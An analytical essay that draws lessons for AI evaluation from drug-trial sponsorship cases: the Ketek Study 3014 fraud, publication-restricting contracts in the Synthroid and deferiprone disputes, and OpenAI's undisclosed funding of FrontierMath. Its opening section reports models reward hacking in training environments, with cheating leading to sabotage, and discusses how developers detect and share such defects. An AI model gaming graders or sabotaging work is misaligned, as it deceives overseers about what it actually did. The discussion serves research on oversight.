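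Only Anthropic could look for cheating in its training environments and examine the effects, and outsiders learned of the cheating because the company chose to publish. Some other developers also disclose such problems. According to *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, Z.ai has described hacking during the training of its GLM-5.2 model and how it fixed the problem.

Anthropic published its findings without releasing the environments. Its description was still enough for Jose and Stastny to build a different environment, reproduce the harm and confirm that inoculation prompting worked on their model. This is a strong reason to think companies can share useful knowledge about defects while keeping their environments private.

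### What companies could share

Four kinds of knowledge about defects matter most for safety:

| Knowledge | Example | Who usually has it | What it would reveal to a competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The type of defect | Tests demand a function name that the task never mentions | Supplier and AI company | Very little, if the report leaves out the task and its subject |
| How someone detected it | Engineers reviewed tasks that a strong model kept failing | Supplier and AI company | Little, unless the method depends on a private monitoring tool |
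| The repair | Remove the repository's history during the attempt and restore it for scoring | Supplier and AI company | Very little |
| The effect on the trained model | Cheating led to sabotage, and permission to hack prevented this | AI company | More, including weaknesses in the model and details of its training |

Competitors would gain something from the first three, since they could avoid paying to find the same fault themselves. A company can keep its training priorities private by leaving out of its report the task's wording, answer and field, the supplier's name, and the number of similar tasks the company bought.

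The effect on the trained model is the most sensitive item and the hardest to replace, since suppliers usually can't provide it. A company could reveal less by reporting a comparison, such as how much more often a model misbehaved after training with the faulty grader than with the repaired one. It would not have to publish the model's scores on useful work.

Detailed descriptions of hacks also carry a risk. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues reported preliminary evidence that training a model on documents that merely discuss its tendency to hack can make it hack more or less. Defect reports should therefore describe hacks in general terms and be kept out of training data. OpenAI recommends protecting benchmark files with passwords and adding marker text so that developers can filter them out. Both precautions would also work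 for defect reports.

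## The Ketek trial: drug testing paid for by the sponsor

Ketek (telithromycin) is an antibiotic that the drug maker Aventis developed for pneumonia, sinusitis and flare-ups of chronic bronchitis. In April 2001 a committee of outside experts advised the FDA not to approve Ketek unless Aventis showed in a large trial that it was safe, according to BioCentury's *Political science* (2006). Aventis paid for this trial, Study 3014, and hired the CRO Pharmaceutical Product Development (PPD) to monitor it. PPD's monitors suspected fraud at the site with the most patients. They told Aventis, which sent the site's data to the FDA anyway.

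Most of the details come from *Ketek Clinical Study Fraud* (2008), the transcript of a hearing held by the US House Committee on Energy and Commerce. A former PPD monitor, three criminal investigators who had worked on the case for the FDA, and executives of the companies involved testified under oath about events six years earlier. Some had their own conduct to defend. They disagreed mainly about what Aventis had understood at the time.

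### A trial in one winter

Study 3014 enrolled more than 24,000 patients at over 1,800 sites in less than four months. Half were to take Ketek and half another common antibiotic. Aventis wanted to see how the drug performed in everyday medicine, so it used ordinary doctors' practices, many of which had little experience with trials. It also wanted to finish within one winter, when chest and sinus infections are common.

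Aventis paid the doctors $400 per patient. Scoop's *Lawmakers Demand Answers About Ketek From FDA*, citing the Wall Street Journal, divides this into $100 for signing a patient up, $150 for submitting results and $150 once the doctor had answered all questions about them. Douglas Loveland, an FDA criminal investigator, described a simpler system in which doctors registered each patient on an automated telephone line, and the line then prompted the accounts department to send $400. He called this a very low rate for a trial.

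Aventis recommended at most 50 patients per site but set no firm limit. A doctor with 50 patients would earn $20,000. Anne Kirkman-Campbell, a doctor in Gadsden, Alabama, enrolled 407 patients, about 1 per cent of the city's adults. At the full rate, she would earn $162,800. Another site in Gadsden enrolled 12 patients.

PPD received about $20 million for its own work and about $8 million more to pass on to the doctors. Aventis also paid the Copernicus Group, a private company, to act as the institutional review board, a committee that protects people who take part in research. Copernicus made $375,000 from the study.

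### What the monitors found

Ann Marie Cisneros, a PPD monitor, visited Kirkman-Campbell's practice in February 2002 after colleagues warned her about it. She found a discrepancy in every consent form she checked, and one signature looked to her like a blatant forgery. Kirkman-Campbell had enrolled her entire staff. She had also enrolled patients within minutes of each other, and at times when the office was closed. No patient had dropped out or missed a follow-up, which is unusual in such a large group.

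PPD also analysed the site's blood tests. Results from different patients were suspiciously alike, which suggested that someone had split one person's blood into several samples and labelled them as coming from different patients.

An Aventis auditor, on a first assignment for the company, had already visited the site in January, expecting about 100 patients and finding about 360. The auditor spent two days just on consent forms, then told Aventis that the site needed closer monitoring. Enrolment in the whole trial ended about a week later. A course of treatment lasted only five or ten days, so PPD's monitors could do little to protect the patients or improve the data by the time they arrived in February.

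PPD described its concerns to Aventis in a conference call on 4 March. Cisneros had already telephoned Copernicus, which had the authority to contact patients directly. Cisneros said the company's president, Sharon Hill Price, shared her concerns but preferred to wait and see what Aventis did. Price denied taking the call. Copernicus had an employee's note of it, which Price said nobody had passed on. Copernicus later received 83 memos about violations at the site and reviewed none of them, because its policy at the time did not require it to.

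### What Aventis did with the warnings

Aventis asked a statistician to examine the blood tests. The statistician lacked the data for the preferred analysis, so they compared the variation at Kirkman-Campbell's site with that at another site and found no conclusive evidence of fraud. PPD's analysis had also raised suspicion without proving anything. But the consent forms and enrolment times had already raised doubts about the site, so an inconclusive test was a poor reason to trust it.

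Speaking to the patients would have been more useful, but Aventis had not done so, according to Paul Chew, head of US research at Sanofi-Aventis, the company formed when Sanofi bought Aventis in 2004. The FDA's investigators did speak to patients, and learned that many did not know they were in a trial. Most of the trial's patients were real people with real medical files, which made the fraud harder to detect on paper.

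Aventis also found an answer to almost every other warning. It accepted that Kirkman-Campbell might have seen patients during the day and registered them all in her time off. It dealt with the faulty paperwork by retraining her and adding memos to the files. Loveland said the forgery allegation stopped getting attention.

The study director told Loveland that Aventis would submit the data unless it had reasonable proof of fraud. Loveland thought this was the wrong standard: "Whether it is fraud or sloppy, it is not reliable." Loveland was right, because a sponsor wants its data to count, and if it keeps everything it cannot prove fraudulent, it benefits from not looking very hard.

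In June 2002 a PPD employee warned Aventis of conflicting information about whether some patients had consented and which drug they had taken. Aventis's study manager replied that it was "too late to change anything in the database". Aventis sent the results to the FDA in late July.

Kirkman-Campbell's patients made up only about 1.7 per cent of the total, but she was not the only problem. Aventis audited ten sites and found significant problems at all of them. They were among the highest-enrolling sites, where fraud for money is most likely, so they say little about the other 1,800. Still, nobody knew how much of the data was bad, and this matters in a safety trial because invented patients rarely suffer side effects. If a share *f* of the patients are invented and stay healthy on paper, then

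observed rate of harm = (1 − *f*) × true rate of harm.

If *f* is 2 per cent, the error is small, but nobody can correct for it without knowing *f*. Recording the wrong drug is a different kind of error, which makes the two drugs look more alike. Both errors tend to hide any extra danger from the new drug.

### The company's reply

Sanofi-Aventis said in 2007 that Aventis had been "unaware at the time" that the problems at the site reflected fraud, MM&M reported. Chew told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that Aventis had acted in good faith and believed it had dealt with the violations. The site had received four monitoring visits and more than 165 telephone calls. Chew also pointed out that criminal investigators have tools that companies lack.

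Aventis did report two other doctors to the FDA in June 2002 for persistently refusing to cooperate, which counts against the idea that it wanted to hide every problem. This also shows that Aventis could report a doctor without first proving fraud. Chew said that in hindsight the company should have called the FDA about Kirkman-Campbell too.

Sanofi-Aventis has since changed its rules. It now visits sites soon after they enrol their first patients, and limits how many they can enrol until someone has checked their data. It also investigates serious violations even when nobody suspects fraud.

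Cisneros disputed the company's account. "I knew it, PPD knew it, and Aventis knew it," she said. Loveland believed that Aventis should have known, but could not prove beyond reasonable doubt that it did.

### What the regulator did

The FDA discovered the fraud through a routine nine-day inspection in October 2002. The FDA's *Notice of Opportunity for Hearing*, part of its later effort to disqualify Kirkman-Campbell from research, lists the suspected invention of patients and data, and the enrolment of ineligible people. She pleaded guilty in 2003. FDAnews' *FDA Criticizes Sanofi-Aventis for Failing to Act on Ketek Trial* reports that she had falsified records to make it appear that a fictional patient existed. The court sentenced her to 57 months in prison and ordered her to repay Aventis, which it regarded as her victim.

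The FDA was much slower to investigate Aventis. In 2003 Robert West, the agent who had built the case against Kirkman-Campbell, asked the FDA's drug centre to inspect other sites. Senator Charles Grassley, who investigated the FDA's handling of Ketek, said that West wanted to cover all of the roughly 70 sites with more than 100 patients. West heard that the centre had declined for lack of staff and money. The centre had already inspected eight sites, more than the usual one or two.

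In January 2003 the FDA's outside advisers discussed the study without knowing about its problems. FDA officials later said they had kept quiet to protect the criminal investigation, according to the Pink Sheet's *Contentious Ketek correspondence*. *Grassley slams FDA for citing fraudulent safety study*, from Senator Grassley's office, quotes an internal FDA memo of 25 March 2004, written a week before the agency approved Ketek. The memo found "multiple instances of fraud" and concluded that nobody could be confident in the data from any of the sites.

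The officials said they had not relied on Study 3014 for the approval and had checked it only for evidence against the drug. This is reasonable, since a dishonest doctor is more likely to hide side effects than to invent them. But the FDA still lacked the large, reliable safety trial its advisers had asked for. The agency instead used other evidence, including reports from countries where Ketek was already on sale. These reports miss many cases because doctors often don't file them.

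David Ross, a doctor who had reviewed Ketek at the FDA, criticized this substitution in the New England Journal of Medicine in April 2007. He also wrote that managers had pressed reviewers to change their conclusions. Lamb's *Former FDA Physician David Ross Criticizes Agency's Handling Of Ketek Case* quotes Ross's article and the FDA's reply, in which officials denied intending to deceive the advisers or the public. According to the Pink Sheet, the officials did not address the alleged pressure on reviewers.

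Ross wrote that doctors had linked Ketek to 12 cases of acute liver failure, four of them fatal, by mid-2006, and to 53 cases of liver damage by the end of that year. These figures do not show how often Ketek caused harm, because they leave out how many people took it. Even an honest trial might have missed the danger. If a drug caused liver failure in 1 patient in 10,000, there would be about a 30 per cent chance of no cases in a trial where 12,000 people took it.

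In February 2007 the FDA withdrew its approval of Ketek for bronchitis and sinusitis. Sanofi-Aventis told doctors in its *Ketek (telithromycin) Dear Healthcare Professional Letter* (2007) that the benefits no longer justified the risks for these illnesses. The FDA still thought the benefits justified the risks for pneumonia.

The FDA opened a criminal investigation of Aventis in March 2006, after Kirkman-Campbell told West from prison that the company had known about the fraud. Federal prosecutors declined to bring charges, partly because the FDA had approved Ketek without relying on the study, which would have made a conviction for submitting it very unlikely. Loveland would have preferred to charge the company with a lesser offence that did not require proof of intent, but that offence covered false reports about medical devices, not drugs.

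In October 2007, more than five years after receiving the data, the FDA (2007) sent the company a warning letter for failing to make its investigators follow the study plan and the rules. According to a Wall Street Journal summary of the letter, quoted in Drug Injury Watch's *New Information From FDA On Alleged Problems With Ketek Safety Study 3014*, the FDA had found no evidence that Aventis either fixed the problems or removed and reported the doctors responsible.

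### Repeat business and the duty to the client

Kirkman-Campbell earned more for each patient she enrolled, whether or not the data were any good. Aventis also wanted patients quickly, so this arrangement did not set her interests against the sponsor's. Holding back part of the fee until a doctor has answered questions helps only a little, because it rewards tidy paperwork as much as honest work.

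The hope of more business also influenced people at the site. Cisneros overheard Kirkman-Campbell tell Aventis's study manager that she would let the monitor stay if Aventis gave her more studies. Kirkman-Campbell later took part in a small Aventis trial of insulin. West said that sales representatives from drug companies let Kirkman-Campbell enter their names as patients because they wanted to keep her business.

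The evidence doesn't suggest that PPD softened its findings, although it had a commercial reason to keep Aventis happy. Loveland described PPD's warnings as loud, bright and repetitive. The greater problem was that PPD sent them only to Aventis. The contract required PPD to tell Aventis about doctors who broke the study plan. PPD had no authority to remove those doctors, and Aventis kept responsibility for dealing with the regulator.

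PPD's chief executive, Fred Eshelman, said the contract was the main reason the firm had not told the FDA about Kirkman-Campbell. The two companies had also disagreed about whether the problems amounted to fraud. But Eshelman conceded that, regardless of the contract's terms, "we could still do whatever we wanted to". PPD once called the FDA for advice about another doctor in the study, without giving names, but never got an answer.

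Cisneros's experience suggests that staff had less freedom than this. After she left PPD, its lawyers called her twice to remind her of her confidentiality agreement. She testified that they told her not to speak to the FDA unless Aventis approved and PPD's lawyers were present.

PPD was therefore independent enough to find the problem and report it honestly to its client, but not to report it to anyone else. An outside AI evaluator would be in the same position if its contract let it report a dangerous result only to the company whose model it had tested. A right to go to a regulator would help if the evaluator's staff knew about it and someone at the regulator responded when they called.

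### When a laboratory's data cannot be trusted

Makers of generic drugs often pay CROs to show that a copy delivers as much medicine into the blood as the original. Synapse Labs, in Pune, India, did this work for many companies. After inspectors found irregularities in its data and record-keeping, the European Medicines Agency recommended in December 2023 that countries suspend several hundred generic medicines that depended on its studies. The agency re-examined the recommendation and confirmed it in March 2024.

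Companies with adequate data from another source could keep their medicines on sale. Countries could also delay a suspension if patients had no good alternative. Once the agency had good reason to distrust the laboratory, each company had to supply sound evidence, and the agency did not have to show that any particular study was false. Aventis had applied the opposite rule to its own data.

This response also depended on knowing which medicines Synapse had tested. No comparable public record shows which AI models were trained on which supplier's environments. If a supplier's graders turned out to be faulty, people outside the companies could not list the affected models.

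Regulators do not always act this openly. Garver's *In Second Case of Flawed Drug Research, FDA Response Was Slow and Secretive* compares the FDA's handling of misconduct at two CROs. In the more recently exposed case, drugs had reached the market despite fraudulent studies.

### Do sponsored studies favour the sponsor?

Fraud cases cannot show whether sponsorship affects ordinary research. Lundh and colleagues studied this question in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review for Cochrane, which assembles medical evidence. They collected 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies.

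They calculated a risk ratio, the share of sponsored studies that were favourable divided by the share of other studies that were. The ratio was 1.27 for favourable results on whether a treatment worked, based on nearly 3,000 studies, and 1.34 for favourable overall conclusions, based on nearly 4,600. If 50 of every 100 other studies were favourable on each measure, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would have favourable results and about 67 would have favourable conclusions. They had too little data to tell whether sponsorship affected findings about harm.

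The review found that sponsored studies did about as well as the others on standard quality checks, such as whether patients were assigned to treatments at random and whether researchers kept track of them. Sponsored studies did better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who was receiving which treatment. Something the standard checks miss must therefore account for the difference.

One candidate is the choice of comparator, the treatment a study compares the new drug with. A sponsor can choose a weak comparator, or give a strong one at too low a dose, even in a study that is otherwise perfectly run. Ross raised a related problem with Ketek, complaining that the FDA had accepted trials that could not show whether the drug worked. BioCentury noted that Congress's auditors were reviewing antibiotic approvals based on "non-inferiority" studies, which aim to show that a new drug is not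 much worse than an old one. But most sinusitis clears up without treatment, so two useless drugs could do equally well in such a study.

A more innocent explanation is that companies are good at choosing which drugs to test. They drop weak candidates early, so by the time they pay for a large trial, they have reason to expect success. Public funders may be more willing to test treatments nobody is sure about. Sponsored studies would then have better results even if nobody had influenced them.

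This probably explains part of the difference, but it can't easily explain all of it. Lundh and colleagues found that conclusions agreed with results less often in sponsored studies, and choosing better drugs would not cause that. Direct comparisons between rival drugs are also hard to explain this way. Heres and colleagues (2006) found that about 90 per cent of sponsored trials comparing newer antipsychotic drugs favoured the sponsor's drug. Their paper is titled *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, but the three drugs cannot all be better than one another.

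Sponsors may also publish their favourable studies more readily. The review's ratios combine all these causes, so they do not measure how much bias a sponsor's funding causes. They are still a reason to examine more than an evaluation's technical quality. An AI company that pays for an evaluation could gain an advantage from the choice of tasks or rival models, and a careful check of the graders would not reveal it.

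### What restrains drug sponsors

A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States without evidence from trials. Study 3014 took place because the FDA's advisers insisted on it. AI companies generally have more say than drug companies over whether outsiders test a product before its release, and on what terms. The European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, but a developer doesn't need a favourable result from an outside trial before selling one.

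The FDA can also examine the original records behind a study, both at the sponsor's offices and where the doctors work. It inspected Kirkman-Campbell under its Bioresearch Monitoring Program, which checks how researchers conduct studies and protect patients. Access to original records was essential in the Ketek case because the evidence of fraud was in consent forms, medical charts and telephone records, which a summary of results would have left out.

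The nearest equivalent in AI to a patient's chart is the full record of a model's attempt at a task. Such records revealed the leaked answers in SWE-bench Verified, but outsiders can normally see the records from a private environment or evaluation only if the AI company agrees. An inspector with the right to read a sample of these records could check what a company says about its graders without making the environments public.

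Drug researchers who falsify data can go to prison, as Kirkman-Campbell did. The threat was weaker for Aventis, because prosecutors would have had to prove what its staff knew. The FDA was also slow to use its power to bar convicted people from the industry. Republican staff of the House committee found that the agency took an average of 38 months after a conviction to begin the process. In February 2008 Kirkman-Campbell was in prison but still formally eligible to take part in drug trials.

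General laws against fraud apply to AI companies too. But if nobody has to keep records of an evaluation or show them to an inspector, a false result is much less likely to be discovered.

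## Synthroid and deferiprone: contracts that kept drug findings secret

Drug companies often ask university researchers to sign contracts that restrict publication. These contracts bind people who might otherwise seem freer than a CRO such as PPD to report bad news about a drug, since universities expect their staff to publish and a professor's salary doesn't usually depend on one sponsor. In the 1990s, two companies used such contracts to try to keep unwelcome findings secret. The dispute over Synthroid was mainly about money, and the dispute over deferiprone was about the safety of patients who were still taking the drug.

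### Synthroid

Synthroid is a brand of levothyroxine, a synthetic hormone for people whose thyroid gland makes too little. It dominated a market worth $600 million a year, helped by its maker's claim that other versions were not bioequivalent, meaning they did not deliver the same amount of hormone into the blood at the same rate. No adequate trials had settled whether this was true, according to *Thyroid Storm*, an editorial in the medical journal JAMA (Rennie, 1997).

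In 1987 Flint Laboratories, which then made Synthroid, asked Betty Dong of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) to compare the drug with its competitors. Dong had recently published a letter that favoured Synthroid and one other brand over generic versions, and both she and Flint expected Synthroid to do better. Under the contract she signed in 1988, the data were confidential and "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent" from Flint. Dong assumed this was routine. The clause set no limit on how long the company could withhold consent.

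About two dozen patients took Synthroid, another brand and two generics in random order, each for at least six weeks. The researchers measured how much hormone reached the blood, how high its level peaked and how soon, without knowing which product a patient was taking. By the end of 1990 they had found that the four products were bioequivalent by the FDA's general criteria. They estimated that switching to cheaper versions could save $356 million a year. The Los Angeles Times (1997) reported that the estimate assumed only half of prescriptions would be for generics.

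Boots Pharmaceuticals, which had taken over Flint, spent the next four years attacking the study. It criticized the choice of patients, the blood tests and the statistics, and faulted Dong for omitting procedures that were not in the agreed plan. UCSF investigated twice and found only minor, easily corrected problems. Boots had agreed to the statistical methods in advance, and its staff had visited about three times a year without raising any serious concern.

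Gilbert Mayor and two other company employees raised a more substantial objection. They argued that the researchers should have corrected for the hormone already in each patient's blood. With this correction, the products no longer looked interchangeable. Dong's team thought the correction was inappropriate, partly because it produced negative amounts of hormone. Rennie conceded that a key long-term measure of thyroid function was similar on average but differed in individual patients, which might matter to someone changing brands. These are ordinary scientific disagreements, and doctors could have judged them if both sides had been free to publish.

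Only Boots was free to publish the data. JAMA accepted Dong's paper after sending it to five reviewers, some of them consultants to Boots, and planned to publish it in January 1995. Dong withdrew it 12 days before publication. UCSF's lawyers had earlier told her that clauses restricting publication had never stopped a paper, but a new lawyer advised that the university would not defend the researchers if Boots sued. In July, Mayor and his colleagues published their own analysis of Dong's data in a journal where Mayor was an associate editor, without acknowledging the people who had collected the data. By then, BASF had bought Boots's drug business for $1.4 billion, a price that bad news about Synthroid might have lowered.

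The University of California already had a sensible policy, which allowed a sponsor 30 days to comment on a paper and 60 more if it wanted to apply for a patent. But contracts did not generally require central review until 1993, so nobody caught Dong's clause. UCSF could later have asked a court whether the clause was enforceable, but did not. Rennie doubted that the company would have sued if the university had stood by its staff, because of the bad publicity. That was a guess, and the researchers would have faced the lawsuit if it was wrong.

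The company's money may also have discouraged the American Thyroid Association from helping. The association received more than 60 per cent of its commercial sponsorship from Knoll, the BASF subsidiary that by then sold Synthroid. Its members narrowly rejected a proposal to ask Knoll to allow publication. They could not read the paper, and its senior author stayed away from the meeting, partly because the contract forbade him to discuss it.

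The Wall Street Journal made the dispute public in April 1996. In November the FDA told Knoll that it had broken the law in promoting Synthroid, and noted that the company had not disclosed Dong's results. Knoll agreed to let the paper be published later that month, and JAMA published it in April 1997 with its content unchanged.

At $356 million a year, the delay of more than six years could have cost patients and insurers over $2 billion, though less if doctors had been slow to switch. Synthroid users brought a class action, and The Nation reported that Knoll offered to settle for close to $100 million. This is less than a third of one year's estimated savings, so keeping the study secret may still have been profitable.

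### Deferiprone

People with the inherited blood disorder thalassaemia major need regular transfusions, which gradually overload their organs with iron. The standard drug for removing the iron, deferoxamine, is hard on patients. Nancy Olivieri, a specialist at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, wanted to test deferiprone, an alternative that patients could swallow. She needed a sponsor, and the drug maker Apotex agreed to pay.

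The most detailed account is *The Olivieri Report* (2001), from an inquiry for the Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT). The association had intervened in the dispute on Olivieri's side, which is a reason for some caution. But the report quotes the contracts and letters at length, so readers can check much of its reasoning.

Olivieri and a colleague, Gideon Koren, ran two trials for Apotex. One compared deferiprone with the standard drug in 66 patients. Its 1993 contract required the investigators to keep all information secret until a year after the contract ended, and to publish nothing without Apotex's written approval. They could tell regulators what they had found, but only to get the drug approved. The hospital's research ethics board approved a much looser plan for the same trial, under which Apotex could review papers but not block them.

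The other trial followed patients over a longer period, some of them since 1989. Its contract, signed in October 1995, had no confidentiality clause and replaced any earlier agreement about those patients.

In January 1995, liver tests in this longer trial showed more iron than expected in 6 of 21 patients. By early 1996 Olivieri had concluded that deferiprone was controlling iron adequately in only a minority of patients. The chair of the ethics board directed her to tell the patients, and on 20 May she sent the board and Apotex a new consent form. Four days later Apotex ended both trials in Toronto, asked for its drug back and threatened to sue her if she disclosed anything. Michael Spino of Apotex left her a voicemail calling her conclusion incorrect and warning that she would "be subject to legal action" if she tried to convey it to patients.

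Apotex argued that there had been no general loss of response to the drug, and that Koren thought the finding belonged in an annual report. CAUT replies that Olivieri had never claimed a general loss, and points out that later in 1996 a British group reached much the same conclusion as hers.

In 1998 Apotex gave regulators a different reason for ending the trials, alleging that Olivieri had seriously violated the trials' rules. CAUT takes no position on whether any violations spoiled the data, but it doesn't believe they were why Apotex ended the trials. Less than three weeks earlier, Apotex had been discussing a budget to extend one of them. When it ended the trials, it also told the Canadian regulator that Olivieri's wish to change the consent form had finally led it to do so.

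Apotex's threats had no basis in the contract that covered the data, but they were still serious for Olivieri because only an expensive court case could have settled this. An organisation that defends Canadian doctors paid for her lawyers for the first two years. She still told her patients about the risk, but CAUT found that the threats sometimes hindered her from speaking about her research.

Apotex cut off the patients' supply of the drug without notice. The university's dean of medicine persuaded the company to resume it for those who seemed to be benefiting, provided they knew of the risk. Apotex stopped the supply again that autumn, and it remained irregular into early 1997.

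In February 1997 Olivieri found signs that deferiprone might also worsen scarring of the liver, and began moving her patients back to the standard drug. Researchers later disputed this second finding, and many countries have approved deferiprone, including the United States in 2011. Olivieri may have been right to warn people even if she was wrong about the scarring. CAUT argues that an investigator with reasonable grounds to suspect a risk must tell participants, even if other scientists disagree, because otherwise they can't give informed consent to continue. This is persuasive because the scientific argument lasted for years, and the patients had to decide in the meantime whether to keep taking the drug.

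The University of Toronto was in a weaker position than UCSF because its policy let sponsors forbid publication for 12 months. If Olivieri had submitted the 1993 contract for review, the university would probably have approved it. Officials agreed that Apotex was behaving badly, but until 1999 they did little more than ask it to stop. Over the same period, the university was discussing a donation from Apotex. In 1998 the proposed amount was $20 million for the university and $10 million for its teaching hospitals. In 1999 the university's president wrote to the prime minister to oppose changes to drug patent rules that would have hurt Apotex. He later apologized to the university.

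The hospital treated Olivieri worse. In January 1999 it removed her as head of her programme, then restored her authority within weeks under an agreement that also promised financial support if Apotex sued. A review commissioned by the hospital found that she had failed to report the liver risk to the ethics board. CAUT concluded that she had no such duty, because the trials were over by then. It also found that Koren had given the review incorrect testimony. Koren had been sending anonymous letters attacking Olivieri and her supporters, and admitted it only after DNA evidence identified him. The hospital's board referred further allegations against her to the doctors' regulator. *Supplement to the Report of the Committee of Inquiry* (Thompson, Baird and Downie, 2002) describes her exoneration.

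### How common these terms were

Gøtzsche and colleagues (2006) examined the written plans, or protocols, of 88 company-initiated trials that Danish ethics committees had approved, 44 in 1994–95 and 44 in 2004. The sponsor could have prevented publication in half of the trials. Forty of the older protocols and 41 of the newer ones restricted publication in some way.

Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues (2016), in *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, used a larger sample of 647 protocols from Switzerland, Germany and Canada, approved between 2000 and 2003. Of these, 456 mentioned a publication agreement, and 393 of those (86 per cent) gave a company the right to reject papers or at least review them. The wording was often too vague to tell which, so the figure doesn't show how many companies had a veto.

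Readers of the published papers would rarely have known about these terms. Kasenda and colleagues matched 268 of the protocols to papers and found that almost three-quarters of the papers did not mention the agreement. Another 25 papers suggested that the authors had been free to publish, but 18 of those trials had restrictive protocols.

Mello and colleagues (2005) got more reassuring answers from US medical schools. Of the 122 schools they approached, 107 took part, and about 85 per cent said they would not approve a contract that let a sponsor revise papers or decide whether to publish results. The two studies are compatible, because a school can refuse to give a sponsor a veto and still let it review a paper before publication. Schools may also have applied their policies less strictly than they described them, as the University of California's experience with Dong's contract suggests.

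The restrictions were still common a decade later. For *Are investigators’ access to trial data and rights to publish restricted* (2021), Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues obtained documents for 42 Danish trials approved in 2012 and 2013. They found explicit restrictions in 29 of the 32 trials that companies fully sponsored. In 21 of the 42 trials, the sponsor could delay publication, and in 13 the investigators had to accept its comments. None of the consent forms told patients about the restrictions. The researchers had to sign confidentiality agreements to see the documents, so they could not publish detailed examples.

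### Which clauses block a safety warning

Companies have some good reasons to restrict publication. A paper can reveal a manufacturing secret or spoil a patent application, and a hospital that publishes only its small share of a large trial's results may mislead people. Four kinds of clause serve these and other purposes, and they affect safety warnings very differently.

A **review clause** gives the sponsor a fixed time to read a paper and ask for the sponsor's trade secrets to be removed. It need not block a warning, since a researcher can usually describe a danger without explaining how the company makes the product. But even a short delay can be too long. In the Ketek trial, treatment lasted at most ten days, so a warning delayed by 30 days would have reached patients after they had finished the drug. A review clause should therefore exempt urgent safety findings.

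An **approval clause**, like those Dong and Olivieri signed, requires the sponsor's consent to disclose findings, so the sponsor can block a warning unless the contract makes an exception. A time limit on secrecy helps science more than it helps patients. Olivieri's secrecy period would have ended a year after the contract did, but her patients needed the warning immediately.

The sponsor owned all the data in 20 of the 42 trials that Paludan-Müller and colleagues studied. Ownership alone need not block a warning, because a doctor who has seen a patient's liver test can report the danger without owning the result. But if the sponsor can take the records away or stop the tester from analysing them, the tester has little evidence to show anyone. Giving testers the right to keep a copy of the data would solve much of this problem.

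A **non-disparagement clause** forbids statements that damage the sponsor or its product. It can block a warning even if the warning contains only public information, because a true report of a serious risk will harm the product's reputation. Neither dispute depended on such a clause, but Apotex's demand that Olivieri not tell patients about her conclusion would have had the same effect. Because a non-disparagement clause protects no secret, it is the hardest of the four to justify in a testing contract.

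The same distinctions apply to the publication terms of outside AI evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. Confidentiality can also hide who funds the work, as it did when OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark.

### The standards that followed

In 2001 the editors of leading medical journals issued guidelines on researchers' independence from sponsors. Their international committee now advises authors to avoid agreements that interfere with their access to the data or their freedom to publish. Journals can refuse papers from authors who have signed such agreements, so a sponsor that wants a favourable trial published in a good journal has a reason not to impose them. This does much less to protect findings that a sponsor doesn't want published.

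At first, medical schools' contracts with companies often failed to meet the guidelines, according to Duke Health's *Agreements for Industry-Sponsored Clinical Trials Often Fail to Protect Researchers’ Independence* (2002). Researchers at Duke University surveyed 108 US medical schools between November 2001 and January 2002, when the schools had had only a few months to adjust.

In 2001 the University of Toronto and its teaching hospitals agreed that sponsors could not suppress results, and that investigators could keep a copy of their data and disclose safety concerns immediately. Publication delays were normally limited to six months, or 12 in exceptional cases.

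The hospitals then checked 152 contracts signed between April and October of that year. None let a sponsor suppress results indefinitely, and 93 per cent set a limit on delays. Only 82 per cent stated the right to disclose safety concerns, largely because one hospital had assumed that researchers had this right unless a contract removed it. The hospitals were checking their own contracts, which were confidential, so outsiders could not easily verify the figures. Only two sponsors had refused outright to sign on the new terms, which suggests that companies could accept them.

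Toronto's managers also learned that a right to make concerns "public" was too vague. Researchers could face arguments about what the word meant, and sponsors feared that someone might go straight to the newspapers. The managers instead began to list whom researchers could warn: participants, the sponsor, regulators and the ethics boards at every trial site. They also ruled out binding arbitration for disputes about patient safety, because an arbitrator might forbid a doctor to tell patients about a side effect.

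*Industry-University Collaborations in Canada, Japan, the UK and USA* reports that most research universities in the United States and Canada now have written policies that allow only limited delays to publication, usually of less than six months. The Danish trials of 2012 and 2013 suggest that restrictions on publication are still common, though many may be limited delays of this kind.

University policies also don't bind testers outside universities. Rennie and CAUT worried that sponsors would move their trials to more compliant places, including commercial testing firms, and CAUT wanted Canada's research funders to require the same terms everywhere. A commercial tester that insists on the right to warn people can lose work to one that doesn't, unless a regulator or the buyers require that right in every tester's contract.

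## FrontierMath: a benchmark paid for by OpenAI

FrontierMath is a benchmark of hard, unpublished mathematics problems. Epoch AI, the research organisation that published Barber and Denain's interviews, made it with funding from OpenAI. OpenAI left Epoch free to publish any model's score, including poor scores for OpenAI's own models, whereas the drug companies in the Synthroid and deferiprone disputes had tried to keep findings secret. However, the contract kept OpenAI's sponsorship secret.

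Epoch released the benchmark on 7 November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians contributed problems, and the leading models at the time solved fewer than 2 per cent of them. A model answers by submitting a short program that returns a number or another mathematical object, which the grader can check automatically. The problems were new, which was supposed to prevent contamination.

### How the funding became known

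On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced its o3 model and said the model had solved more than 25 per cent of FrontierMath. About seven hours earlier, a new version of Epoch's paper on the benchmark had appeared that thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". The four earlier versions had not mentioned OpenAI, and the new version did not explain what OpenAI could see.

A contractor on the project drew attention to this in January 2025, in a post on the forum LessWrong called *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Contributors had signed non-disclosure agreements, and Epoch had told them not to email each other about the problems, in case the answers leaked. According to the contractor, Epoch had not actively told contributors that OpenAI was paying. The contractor had also heard second-hand that OpenAI had the answers.

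Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologized in the comments. He said the contract had barred Epoch from revealing who funded the benchmark, or that OpenAI had access to much of it, until around the launch of o3. Epoch had told some of the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but not which one.

Epoch AI later gave a fuller account in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Epoch had asked for permission to name OpenAI before the November release and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. It conceded that the contract had never stopped it from telling every contributor that an AI company was the sponsor.

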